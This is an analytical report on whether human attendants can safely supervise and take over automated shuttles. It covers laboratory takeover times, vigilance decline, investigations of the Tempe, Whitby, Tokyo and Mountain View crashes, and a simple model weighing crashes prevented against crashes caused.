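Most laboratory figures do not cover takeovers without a request. Of the 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected, 486 came from conditions with a request. Within the same experiment, people who received no request were 0.58 seconds slower than those who did. Across all experiments, the mean was lower without a request (2.40 seconds against 2.75), but the experiments without one tended to involve Level 2 systems, whose drivers have to watch the road anyway.

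The true difference an alert makes may be much bigger. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, estimates that alerts cut takeover time by 64.7 per cent, which would mean that a person without an alert takes almost three times as long. Another review, *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, also lists silent failures, which come without an alert, among the significant influences on takeover time. The reviews found that a missing alert matters, but their estimates are too far apart for a designer to know how much time to add.

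Even these comparisons may underestimate how long a person takes to respond without an alert. The experiments that Zhang and colleagues combined measured response time from a request to take over or from a definite event on the road, such as a car ahead braking. A silent failure may have no such starting point. Someone who expects the vehicle to brake for an obstacle sees nothing wrong until the vehicle does not slow down when it should.

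Suppose a shuttle travelling at 25 km/h fails to brake 30 metres before an obstacle, where it usually would. The Las Vegas shuttle began to slow at that distance. An attendant with a brake control who notices at that point and takes 2.7 seconds to act will stop the shuttle with about 3 metres to spare. If the attendant takes the extra 0.58 seconds for a missing alert, the shuttle will hit the obstacle at about 8 km/h. Harder braking would prevent this collision but might throw standing passengers to the floor. If the attendant also waits another second to be sure the shuttle is not going to brake, it will hit the obstacle at nearly full speed.

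Evidence from real roads suggests that people catch such failures, though often late. Wang and Zhou collected video and vehicle data from 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems, and studied 6,206 takeovers during ordinary lane keeping or car following. Drivers start many Level 2 takeovers without a request from the system. When drivers braked or steered, they began before the system switched off in 65.6 per cent of cases. The typical lead was only 0.08 seconds, partly because pressing the brake commonly turns the system off.

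Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than it had been in the five seconds before. They estimate that the danger took a median of about 2.1 seconds to ease, and more than five seconds in about a quarter of cases.

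They also reviewed 749 of the more dangerous takeovers by hand. In 323, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. In 97 of those, the video clearly showed a relevant vehicle ahead that was missing from the recorded data, appeared there late or did not match it. These cases look much like silent failures, but the recordings don't show whether a sensor, the tracking software or something else was at fault.

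These drivers had a wheel and pedals in front of them and were required to watch the road. The data also start when a system switched off, so they cannot show how often a driver misses a failure.

### What changes for someone outside the driving seat?

An attendant may be standing, facing passengers or holding something when a problem arises. The figures for seated drivers are still useful because each stage of a takeover can be considered separately.

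The first difficulty is noticing the alert. An attendant who is helping a passenger at the door is likely to miss a light on the dashboard, and one who is standing cannot feel a vibrating seat. A loud alarm in the cabin or a vibrating wristband would work better.

The attendant next has to look at the road. Drivers in Zeeb's experiment took 0.69 seconds to glance from a central screen to the windscreen. An attendant who faces the passengers has to turn around and may have to see past people who are standing. If the shuttle brakes at the same time, the attendant also has to hold on to something. A driver strapped into a seat can easily withstand the 2.5 m/s² braking that began with the alarm in Zeeb's experiment.

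An attendant in the front passenger seat can see the road as well as a driver could and may understand a hazard just as early, but the wheel and pedals are in front of the other seat. They could therefore understand the hazard well before they are able to act, which is the reverse of the order Zeeb found.

The experiments cover full hands better than any other part of the attendant's situation. Holding a device added 1.33 seconds when Zhang and colleagues compared conditions directly, but only 0.56 seconds in a statistical model that used all the studies. Related work by Zhang found that moving the arms from another task to the driving controls takes longer than perceiving and processing the alert, especially when the arms have far to go. Gold's experiment found no significant difference between people who held a tablet and people who used it in a mount, but with only 28 participants it could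 easily have missed one.

Taking over could be even slower with a handheld controller. The people in these experiments had to put something down before they could drive. An attendant has to do that and then find the controller, pick it up, hold it the right way round and perhaps switch the vehicle to manual mode. On the Las Vegas shuttle, the attendant would first have had to open a compartment. An attendant who carries the controller on a strap avoids most of these steps.

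Attendants also have some advantages over the average participant. They travel the same short route many times a day and learn where the shuttle tends to have trouble. Participants who could anticipate a takeover request responded about half a second faster, and participants were a second faster on their second takeover than on their first. But those participants had often practised only minutes earlier, while an attendant may not have driven for weeks and may have stopped paying close attention.

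An attendant away from the controls will probably be slower to take over than a seated driver. Whether that matters depends largely on whether the vehicle is moving. A stopped shuttle travels no distance during the takeover, so the time available depends on what is approaching it. In 2.7 seconds, a truck reversing at 1 km/h covers less than a metre, while a car at 50 km/h covers 38 metres.

An attendant who needs ten seconds to fetch a controller and look around can still move a shuttle that is blocking a junction, if nothing is about to hit it. They cannot stop a shuttle travelling at 25 km/h in time to avoid hitting a pedestrian who steps out 15 metres ahead, because even an average driver with the pedals at their feet would travel 19 metres before touching the brake.

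## Can someone who seldom drives stay alert and in practice?

An attendant may supervise a shuttle for weeks without having to drive it, and then have to drive it well at a few seconds' notice. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why such work is difficult. She wrote about industrial plants, where operators watch automatic controls and step in when something goes wrong, but her argument applies to most jobs that consist of watching a machine.

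### What automation leaves for the person

Designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it. But they can automate only the parts they know how to program, so a person has to do the rest. Bainbridge, quoted in Inner Airmanship (2018), calls what is left "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and says designers may have given little thought to supporting the person who does them. Designers also make errors, which someone then has to catch.

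On a shuttle route, the software drives the empty, straight stretches, and the attendant handles badly parked vans, roadworks and unforeseen faults. Driving the easy stretches would have kept the attendant familiar with the vehicle and the road. When the software drives them instead, "automation can make the difficult parts of the human operator's task more difficult", as Bainbridge wrote in a passage quoted in Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020). More reliable software makes this worse in one respect, because the attendant takes over less often and so gets less practice.

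An attendant may take over late or clumsily because their attention has drifted, they have trusted the software too much, or they have forgotten how to drive the vehicle well. These problems call for different remedies.

**Declining vigilance.** Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. It can fade even when people try hard, because watching is tiring mental work. An attendant's shift lasts for hours, but *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project* (Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst, 2024) cites research by Warm and colleagues that found attention dropping off after fifteen minutes.

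Someone who has seen a shuttle stop for a thousand pedestrians may look away, expecting it to stop for the next one. Parasuraman and Riley call this over-reliance "misuse" of automation and say it can lead to monitoring failures. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reviews evidence of it from simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aircraft crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail, so supervision tends to get worse as a system becomes more reliable.

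Bainbridge describes how an experienced plant operator changes a setting with a few well-judged actions, while a beginner overshoots in both directions before settling on the right level, much like a driver who keeps correcting the steering. Physical skills fade without use, so a once-experienced operator who has only been monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one", according to a sentence quoted in *AI and the ironies of automation*.

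There is little evidence that shuttle attendants lose their driving skills because they seldom drive. In *Real-world observations and human factors evaluation of AV shuttle operations*, Fox and Martelaro (2025) name skill loss as a risk but do not measure it.

When the shuttle has already stopped, an earlier lapse of attention may do little harm, because the attendant usually has time to look around. But extra time doesn't restore a lost skill, and steering a shuttle around a parked van takes fine control.

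### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's own automated driving system. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had an ordinary steering wheel and pedals. The system had been driving for about 19 minutes, and the car approached Herzberg at 45 mph (72 km/h) on a dry, lit road.

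The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and cameras.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 s | Vasquez looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | The system detects Herzberg, about 107 m ahead |
| 3.9 s | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver could be expected to notice Herzberg |
| 1.2 s | The system recognises that a collision is imminent, but holds back from braking |
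| About 1 s | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 s | The system sounds an alarm and begins a plan to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 s | Vasquez starts to steer left |
| 0 s | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The system tracked Herzberg throughout but classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the system ignored her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

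When the system finally detected the emergency, it waited a second before responding. Uber had included this delay in case the detection was false and to let the safety driver take control. By then, the system could not have prevented the crash within its braking limits, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard merely to soften an impact. The alarm therefore came after Vasquez had looked up.

Vasquez had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console, where it streamed a television show throughout the trip. She looked down in that direction for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash happened one lap later.

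According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time to prevent the crash. In laboratory experiments, drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds to take over, which falls within that range. An attentive driver would therefore probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe, though a slow one might still have hit her.

Vasquez seems to have had the ability to take over. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. In the crash, she began to steer about a second after looking up. She had supervised a car on this route 73 times, and her three weeks of training included exercises with dummies that simulated jaywalking pedestrians. The NTSB ruled out inexperience and fatigue as factors.

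Boredom during the trip doesn't fully explain her behaviour either. The show began streaming at 9:16 pm, about three minutes before the car reached a public road, which suggests over-reliance more than fading vigilance. The NTSB likewise calls her prolonged distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", its term for poor monitoring of a system that seldom fails.

Drivers of ordinary cars look at their phones too, so automation may not be the whole explanation. But it let Vasquez look away for longer without consequences. Someone who looked down for 26.5 seconds while driving an ordinary car would soon leave the lane.

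Vasquez disputed part of this account. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let her record unusual events, but the tablet's records show no interaction near the time of the crash. Fox News reported that her lawyers later said in court that she had been looking at a messaging app for Uber employees while the show was playing.

### What Uber had removed

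Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat while the other sat beside them with a laptop and recorded anything unusual. Uber then installed the tablet, which made the recording easier, and gave both jobs to one person. The company told the NTSB that this let it run more test cars. According to Fortune (2019), other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

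The NTSB argues that the second person had been another pair of eyes and a reminder to the safety driver to do the job. Without that person, the safety driver also had to use the tablet, which meant looking away from the road.

Uber had cameras facing its safety drivers but rarely checked the recordings. The recordings it checked between April 2017 and February 2018 showed 18 people breaking its ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of Vasquez before the crash, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

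Uber had also switched off the Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path. Automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates the system's performance. But in a closed-course reconstruction by Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, a standard Volvo avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

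The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of safety drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

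Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to The Independent. If she completed probation successfully, the court could reclassify the felony as a misdemeanor. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect Vasquez, or anyone else, to respond instantly in such a situation.

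The article's question is what the law can fairly demand of a safety driver. The NTSB's timings partly answer it, because they show that an attentive person would have had a few seconds to respond.

Vasquez had more control than almost any shuttle attendant. She had a driving seat, a full set of controls, permission to use them and instructions to keep her hands and foot hovering over them, but none of this helped while she was looking at the console.

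### Too many interventions, or too few?

A person who often has to intervene is less likely to stop paying attention to the road, but may get tired. Fox and Martelaro, of Carnegie Mellon University, observed and interviewed attendants on automated shuttles in several American cities. At one site with complex traffic, attendants often had to take over the driving, and they described the work as mentally and physically tiring.

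The shuttles' design made it harder. The seats gave poor back support, and attendants had to keep twisting around to see. They often had to raise their arms to use the display, which added to the strain and made their inputs less accurate. Fox and Martelaro recommend better seats and a display that lets attendants watch both the passengers and the road without constantly turning.

Flower and colleagues, at the University of the West of England, got a much more positive account from six bus drivers who supervised an automated minibus in Oxfordshire in 2023. The bus first ran a 12-minute circuit of a business park, and later a 10 km round trip to a railway station at up to 40 mph (64 km/h). None of the drivers reported boredom or trouble concentrating, and they said they were less tired than after an ordinary bus shift.

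They also intervened often. On the business park circuit, three of them reported taking over two to four times a lap, or once every three to six minutes, not counting the places where they always had to drive. A former Waymo safety driver told Reuters in 2021 that he had intervened about 30 times a day in San Francisco, according to Insurance Journal's *It Turns Out That Humans Are Secret Weapon for Autonomous Vehicle Startups*. Over an eight-hour day, that is once every 16 minutes. He said the work kept you "on your toes", though his account is anonymous and describes software that is now five years old.

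So the number of interventions can't be the only thing that makes the work tiring. The Waymo driver had to deal with surprises, such as a car that did not brake soon enough for a red light. The Oxfordshire drivers learned where their bus would brake harshly and took over beforehand. They also sat in a proper driving seat, usually had a colleague aboard, and swapped places every hour or two. They were volunteers, proud to take part in a new project that lasted only weeks, which probably made them more positive about it.

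Flower and colleagues suggest that the bus's limitations may have helped keep the drivers alert, because they never had to watch passively for long. The researchers did not measure attention or takeover times, so the drivers may have been less alert than they felt.

There were early signs of over-reliance too. At first the drivers took control "for every small reason", but as the bus improved and they got used to it, they intervened less. One said the bus had mounted the kerb at a roundabout. He had not taken over immediately because it often went close to the kerb and usually corrected itself. His patience may have been reasonable, but repeated experiences like this can teach a driver to wait too long.

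This makes it hard to select people for the job. An earlier review by the same university listed the aptitudes the job requires. Any good bus driver needs many of them, such as concentration, conscientiousness and resistance to fatigue. Others are specific to automated vehicles, including the ability to resume control quickly, to maintain driving skills with little practice, and to trust the system to the right degree. But an applicant who trusts the system too little during training may trust it too much a few months later.

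The bus company chose its six drivers mainly by their experience and their records of collisions and complaints, and the developer of the automated driving system trained them in less than two days. This approach seems to have worked for people who had driven buses for 4 to 16 years. Flower and colleagues caution that it may not work for recruits without that experience, or for a bus that drives itself for long periods. An attendant hired mainly to help passengers could lack that experience and work on such a bus.

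### Do the remedies work?

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 with new cameras, two people in each car and shorter stints in the driver's seat. The NTSB concluded that the second person and the cameras began to address the problem, but it did not measure their effect.

The new cameras monitored where the safety driver was looking. If the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, a chime sounded and their supervisor received a report. Vasquez would almost certainly have triggered such a system long before the crash, since seven of her glances away in the last three minutes lasted at least 3 seconds. The chime might have come too late in the final emergency. If it sounded after 3 seconds, she would have had about 3 seconds left to look up, understand the scene and brake. The reports to her supervisor might have mattered more, if somebody had acted on them.

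Gaze monitoring has two weaknesses for attendants. A camera can show that someone is facing the road, but not that they have understood what is on it. Attendants also often have good reasons to turn away from the road, unlike the person in a fixed seat whom Uber's camera monitored.

The case for two-person crews rests mainly on reasoning and on the timing of the Tempe crash, which happened about five months after Uber went from two people per car to one. The timing is suggestive, but one crash isn't enough to tell how much safer the second person made the cars. In Oxfordshire, one driver said watching his colleague was useful, but most of the six drivers eventually felt they could manage alone, and the bus company let them choose. At Atlanta rates of pay, a second driver would also add about $40 an hour, which is hard to justify on a small shuttle except during early testing.

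Shorter shifts help with tiredness, but they would probably not have prevented the Tempe crash, because Vasquez had been on public roads for only 39 minutes. Uber afterwards limited people to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two. If attention starts to drop after fifteen minutes, that break comes far too late to prevent it. The Oxfordshire drivers tried swapping every hour, went back to two-hour stints within days, and mostly thought they could do longer. Their opinion is useful evidence about comfort, but people are not always good judges of their own alertness.

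Scheduled manual driving is meant to keep attendants' driving skills from fading. Bainbridge's argument supports it, and airlines and railways have rules for keeping staff in practice. But neither the Carnegie Mellon nor the West of England researchers compared attendants who practised regularly with those who did not, so their work cannot show how much practice is enough.

The Oxfordshire drivers got driving practice without anyone scheduling it. They usually spent two days a week on the automated bus and also had their regular bus duties. Even on the automated bus, they had to steer around roadworks and parked vehicles themselves. An attendant hired only to supervise has no ordinary bus to drive on other days, and gets less practice as the software improves. An operator could have attendants drive the shuttle to and from its depot, or take it around the route once before passengers board.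 That would keep them familiar with the controls but add to the risk of a collision.

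## What has gone wrong when the attendant did drive?

In December 2021, an attendant in Whitby, Ontario, was manually driving an automated shuttle with no passengers when it ran off the road and hit a tree, leaving him with life-threatening injuries. Two other collisions also followed an action by the person aboard. In Tokyo, the operator had pressed a button that made a slowing bus continue towards a pedestrian crossing, and in Mountain View, California, a safety driver had just taken the wheel.

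| | Whitby, 2021 | Tokyo, 2021 | Mountain View, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | Steering and speed | Buttons to go, slow down and stop | Full driving position |
| Mode | Manual | Automatic | Manual, moments after a takeover |
| Automatic protection | Off | On, but no longer covering the pavement beside the crossing | Self-driving system disengaged |
| Person hurt | The attendant | A pedestrian | A motorcyclist |

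### Whitby: manual mode without protection

The Whitby shuttle was an eight-seat Olli made by the American company Local Motors. It had entered service only weeks before the crash, on a six-kilometre loop from a railway station. On 16 December it was out of service, with only the 23-year-old attendant aboard, when it "lost control", crossed the opposite lane and hit a tree, according to the police statement in *Durham Police* (Today's Northumberland, 2022). Global News reported that by early January the attendant had left hospital and police expected him to recover fully.

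Police found that the attendant had been driving in manual mode before and during the crash, and that the hazard protections designed for autonomous mode were therefore off. Durham Region Transit, the local transit agency, confirmed this in *Whitby Autonomous Vehicle Electric shuttle pilot conclusion*. A spokesperson for the region said the crash "was not a failure of the collision avoidance technologies on the vehicle", as Yakub (2022) reports in *What autonomous shuttle setbacks in Whitby and Toronto tell us about safety*. That is true only because the technologies were not running, and it leaves open whether manual mode should have switched them off.

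Toronto was testing an Olli 2.0 at the time. The City of Toronto's *West Rouge Automated Shuttle Trial Case Study* describes how that shuttle drove itself by following a path stored in a digital map and using lidar and radar to detect other road users. Its top speed was 20 km/h in automated mode and 40 km/h in manual mode. If the Whitby shuttle had the same limits, its attendant could drive it twice as fast as the software could, with no automatic braking to correct a mistake.

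At a braking rate of 3 m/s², a shuttle travelling at 20 km/h stops in about 5 metres if its software brakes at once. A person driving at 40 km/h who takes one second to react needs about 32 metres. The higher limit was still useful, because the streets on the Toronto route had speed limits of 40 to 50 km/h and a shuttle doing 20 km/h would hold up traffic.

Police established which mode the shuttle was in, but that doesn't explain why it left the road. AutoGuardian led the pilot and trained the attendants. Its chief executive, Tenille Houston, told Yakub it was an "operator error not following the training precisely as intended". The company required applicants to have at least five years' driving experience and no moving violations in the past three, and it looked for people who had driven buses, snowploughs or forklifts. Attendants had to complete substantial training before driving the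 shuttle manually on the road.

Houston may be right, but AutoGuardian had an interest in the answer because its own training was another possible explanation. Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone also gives reason to expect that a company would readily blame the person nearest the controls. An independent finding would help. Police told CTV News they were investigating alongside Ontario's Ministry of Labour (*1 person taken to hospital after collision in Whitby*), but the public accounts of the crash include no conclusion from the ministry. Local Motors went out of business in January 2022, for reasons unrelated to the crash, and both Ontario pilots ended.

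Houston also argued that the crash showed the need for more advanced automation, with sensors rather than people reacting to the surroundings. The same facts could equally support leaving the sensors and automatic brakes on while a person drives.

### Tokyo: who braked, and when?

On 26 August 2021 a Toyota e-Palette electric bus turning right at a junction in the Paralympic athletes' village hit Aramitsu Kitazono, a visually impaired judo athlete, on a pedestrian crossing. He suffered cuts and bruises and missed his event. Autoblog reported that Toyota's president, Akio Toyoda, said the operator had been turning the bus under manual control with a joystick, and that it hit Kitazono at 1 or 2 km/h.

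The official investigation report, *自動運転車事故調査報告書* (2023), contradicts the joystick story. 自動運転車事故調査委員会, a Japanese committee that investigates accidents involving automated vehicles, found that the bus was in automatic mode. The operator had a touchscreen with "GO" and "SLOW DOWN" buttons and a separate emergency stop switch. He could not steer or, once the bus was moving, make it go faster.

His authority was therefore limited to slowing the bus, stopping it and deciding when it should proceed. But the bus was operating at Level 2, so he was legally its driver and had to watch for anyone in danger.

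When the sensors detected somebody on a crossing or on the pavement beside it, the bus slowed towards a stop line and would not proceed until the operator pressed GO. Pressing GO also stopped the bus from braking for people detected on the pavement, though it still checked the part of the crossing in its own lane. Without this change, a traffic guide standing on the corner could have kept the bus waiting indefinitely. But it left the operator as the only safeguard for someone about to step off the pavement.

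The committee reconstructed the collision from the vehicle's data and cameras.

| Time relative to the bus stopping | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9.1 s before | The operator presses GO just before the bus comes to a halt |
| About 5 s before | The operator looks towards Kitazono |
| About 4 s before | Kitazono turns towards the crossing as the bus starts to enter it |
| 2.2 s before | The operator presses SLOW DOWN |
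| 1.3 s before | The sensors detect Kitazono within 50 cm, and normal automatic braking begins |
| 1.0 s before | The sensors detect him within 30 cm, and automatic emergency braking begins |
| 0.9 s after | The operator presses the emergency stop |

Toyota (2021) said in its statement of 30 August that the operator had started to slow the bus, that the bus's sensors had activated the automatic brakes and that the operator had "also applied the emergency brakes". All three happened, but the operator applied the emergency brakes only after the bus had stopped.

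The SLOW DOWN button also took effect slowly. The bus was still accelerating when the operator pressed it and didn't begin to slow until 0.6 seconds later, after its speed had risen from about 6.1 to 6.3 km/h. Toyota had programmed the bus to change gradually from accelerating to braking so that passengers wouldn't be jolted.

Toyoda's figure of 1 or 2 km/h looks too low. The committee does not give an impact speed, but its timeline puts the contact roughly one second before the bus stopped. If the bus slowed evenly from 6.3 km/h, it was still moving at about 4 km/h at impact. This is a rough estimate, since the timing comes from video and the braking was not even.

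It is unclear whether pressing the emergency stop instead of SLOW DOWN would have prevented the collision. The committee tried to simulate this but could not get the necessary braking data from Toyota. The emergency stop cut all power to the bus. The control room then had to halt every other bus in the village, and a specialist had to come and restart the stopped bus. An operator might hesitate to cause this disruption for a pedestrian who would probably wait, though nobody has shown that this operator hesitated for that reason.

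### What did the Tokyo operator expect?

Police said the operator knew Kitazono was there but thought he would stop (Payne, 2021, *Toyota suspends Olympics buses after accident*). Electrek, citing local media, similarly reports that the operator expected Kitazono to notice the bus. The committee could not interview either man, but the video suggests how the operator could have made this mistake. It shows a traffic guide at the crossing holding out an arm with a lit baton, a signal for pedestrians to wait. The operator may have expected Kitazono to obey the signal, or the guide to stop him.

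Kitazono, whose sight was very limited, kept walking. The guide had seen him coming but could not tell how well he could see, and did not call out.

The committee concluded that the operator could have predicted the danger about four seconds before the bus stopped, when Kitazono turned towards the crossing. Allowing 0.6 to 1 second for an ordinary driver to reach the brake, the committee estimated that the operator pressed SLOW DOWN about 0.8 to 1.2 seconds late.

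He was working with guides who had learned a different rule. Toyota taught its operators that pedestrians had priority, but the security company that employed the guides had read "bus priority" in the organisers' manual and trained them to hold pedestrians back. Toyota also said that guides had repeatedly asked its operators to drive through promptly while pedestrians were being held back. The security company had wanted traffic lights at the crossings. When the organisers refused, it thought this junction needed six guides, but there were only two.

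In January 2022 Tokyo police referred the operator's case to prosecutors on suspicion of negligent driving causing injury in the collision, and he admitted the allegation, according to Jiji Press' *選手村事故、書類送検 自動運転バス操作のトヨタ社員* (2022). The police found no problem with the vehicle's functions or structure. The committee, which does not assign blame, named the operator's late judgement as one cause, alongside the actions of the guide and the pedestrian and the organisations' failure to agree on safety measures.

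The committee suspected that the limited controls might have affected the operator's response, but said that testing this would require work such as simulator experiments. Lack of training is a less likely explanation, because operators received about 33 hours of practical instruction at a Toyota facility, including emergency stops, before further practice in the village. Even without simulator tests, the committee recommended that a vehicle give anyone responsible for driving it enough control to drive properly. This is close to Flemisch's principle that responsibility should not exceed authority.

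By the time the buses returned on 31 August, Toyota had already put operators in control of acceleration, slowing and stopping. Each bus also carried two safety staff instead of one, according to Kelly in *Toyota to Restart Paralympic Village Driverless Vehicles Following Accident*. Toyota made the warning sound louder, and the number of guides at junctions rose from six to more than 20. Because the buses were due to run for only five more days and so much had changed at once, the absence of another collision would be weak evidence that manual speed control helped.

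### Mountain View: a takeover made out of caution

On the morning of 19 October 2018, a Waymo minivan was driving itself at about 21 mph (34 km/h) in the middle lane of El Camino Real in Mountain View. A car to the left began to move into the minivan's lane to get around a box truck that was blocking two lanes. The safety driver took control and started to move right. A motorcyclist travelling at about 28 mph (45 km/h) had just entered the right lane to overtake, and hit the minivan's rear corner. The rider was injured and was taken to hospital.

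Waymo wrote on the California DMV's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018) that the driver had acted "out of an abundance of caution". In a public account, *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), Waymo's chief executive said the driver had been watching the car ahead and did not see the motorcycle. The self-driving system was tracking both. According to Waymo's simulation, the system would have avoided a collision by slowing down and shifting slightly within its lane.

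The claim is plausible, because the manoeuvre Waymo describes would have kept the minivan out of the motorcyclist's lane. But the company ran the simulation itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Whether the claim is true also depends on what the merging car would have done next, which nobody can observe.

Whatever the software would have done, the driver avoided one danger by steering into another he had not seen. Some of Zeeb's participants did the same, swerving around a broken-down vehicle into an occupied lane. Waymo's drivers had taken defensive driving courses that covered fast-moving situations, so training doesn't remove the problem.

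The Mountain View driver at least had mirrors and a seat facing the road. An attendant standing among passengers may have a much poorer view behind and to the sides, so letting them steer around a moving vehicle could be riskier than letting them brake. Steering slowly around a parked van is less of a problem, because the attendant can stop and look first.

### Does the person know what the vehicle will do?

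Mode confusion occurs when a person is wrong about which mode an automated system is in, or about what that mode does. An attendant might release the controls, believing the software has resumed driving. Or they might drive towards an obstacle in manual mode, expecting the shuttle to brake as it has hundreds of times before.

The second error seems particularly likely in a vehicle like the Whitby shuttle, where the brakes respond to obstacles in one mode but not in the other. However, there is no public evidence that the Whitby attendant made this error, and he may have known that the protections were off.

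The Tokyo bus remained in automatic mode throughout, but pressing GO changed which pedestrians it would brake for. An operator who remembered only that the bus was in automatic mode could have overestimated how much protection it offered. The operators had studied the system in detail, and there is no evidence that this one misunderstood it. But a person can still forget a rule from training at a busy junction.

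Other people were more obviously confused. Before the Games, Toyota had announced that the e-Palette would offer automation up to Level 4, with an operator to monitor it. During the accident it was operating at Level 2, and the committee thought the earlier publicity might have misled people involved in the service. A guide who believes that a bus can drive safely on its own has less reason to stop it. Even Toyota's president said the bus was under manual control when it was actually in automatic mode.

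An indicator light can show which mode is active, but it would not have shown what the GO button did. Operators could avoid some of this confusion by changing modes only at planned places. The City of Toronto concluded from its trial that deliberately mixing manual and automated driving may be appropriate where a vehicle cannot handle the whole route. An attendant who always drives the same difficult junction manually at least knows in advance that the software will not help there.

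### How much can a few crashes tell us?

These cases show how a person's actions can lead to a collision, but not how often this happens. To calculate a rate, researchers would need to know how far attendants drive in manual mode. They would also need to account for driving conditions. Attendants tend to take over where the software performs poorly, so more crashes per kilometre in manual mode could be due to harder conditions.

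Published investigations are not a representative sample either. The Japanese committee normally examines vehicles at Level 3 or above, so it would not usually have examined the Tokyo bus. The government chose the case because of heavy press coverage and public reaction. It is also the only completed case in the committee chair's January 2024 presentation, Suda (2024), *原因究明と再発防止のための事故調査及び情報共有について*.

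Automated driving systems also cause crashes themselves. In August 2025, a Level 2 bus with a driver aboard was travelling along a main road in Hachioji, in western Tokyo, when it suddenly turned left and hit a tree. Three of the 15 people aboard suffered minor injuries. Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *八王子市（高尾地区）における自動運転バスの衝突事故* (2025) attributes the crash to the system, which used outdated position data, steered abruptly and failed to activate its collision avoidance. The driver did not manage to correct the steering in time to prevent the crash. The planned remedies include an independent collision-avoidance function, limits on sudden steering and advance training for drivers.

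Successful interventions are much harder to find in public records than crashes. There is no police report when an attendant drives around a parked van, and an attendant who brakes for a child may never know whether the software would have braked too. Dan Finley of Pacific Western Transportation told Yakub that his company's automated shuttle had taken part in ten Canadian pilots without an incident, but he did not say how often attendants had driven it.

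The Tokyo investigation gives a rare count of operator interventions. Operators pressed the emergency stop 42 times while the village was open for the Olympics, and three times during the Paralympic period up to and including the collision with Kitazono. Some of those stops may have prevented injuries, and others may have been false alarms. Without a description of each stop, the count is not enough to judge whether the operators made the buses safer.

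## When do manual controls lower the total risk?

An attendant who can drive the vehicle will prevent some crashes and may cause others. Manual controls lower the total risk only if the crashes prevented outweigh those caused. Public records contain too little data to count either kind directly, but a short calculation shows what the answer depends on.

### Crashes prevented and crashes caused

Call any situation in which the attendant might step in an encounter, such as a pedestrian near the kerb, a van parked across the lane or a truck backing out of an alley. Four probabilities matter in each encounter:

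- *a* is the chance that the vehicle would crash if the attendant did nothing.
- *d* is the chance that the attendant prevents that crash.
- *f* is the chance that the attendant intervenes when the vehicle would not have crashed.
- *c* is the chance that such a needless intervention causes a crash.

An intervention can be needless in this sense and still be sensible, because the attendant cannot know what the software was about to do.

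In each encounter, the attendant prevents a crash with probability *a·d* and causes one with probability (1 − *a*)·*f·c*. If all crashes are equally severe, the controls help when

*a·d* > (1 − *a*)·*f·c*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that attendants intervene needlessly once in 1,000 encounters, whatever controls they have. With a full driving position, they prevent half the crashes the system would have had, but 2 per cent of their needless interventions cause a crash, perhaps because they swerve into a lane they have not checked. With only a stop control, they prevent 30 per cent of those crashes, since stopping does not remove every hazard, but only 0.2 per cent of their needless stops cause a crash, for instance when a car runs into the back of the shuttle.

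| Chance of a crash without the attendant (*a*) | Crashes per 100,000 encounters without the attendant | Net crashes averted by full control | Net crashes averted by a stop control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 48.0 | 29.8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.1 |

When *a* is 1 in 10,000, an attendant with full control prevents five of the ten crashes and causes two, for a net reduction of three. When *a* is 1 in 100,000, there is only one crash to prevent. The attendant prevents it half the time but still causes two others, because needless interventions are as common as before.

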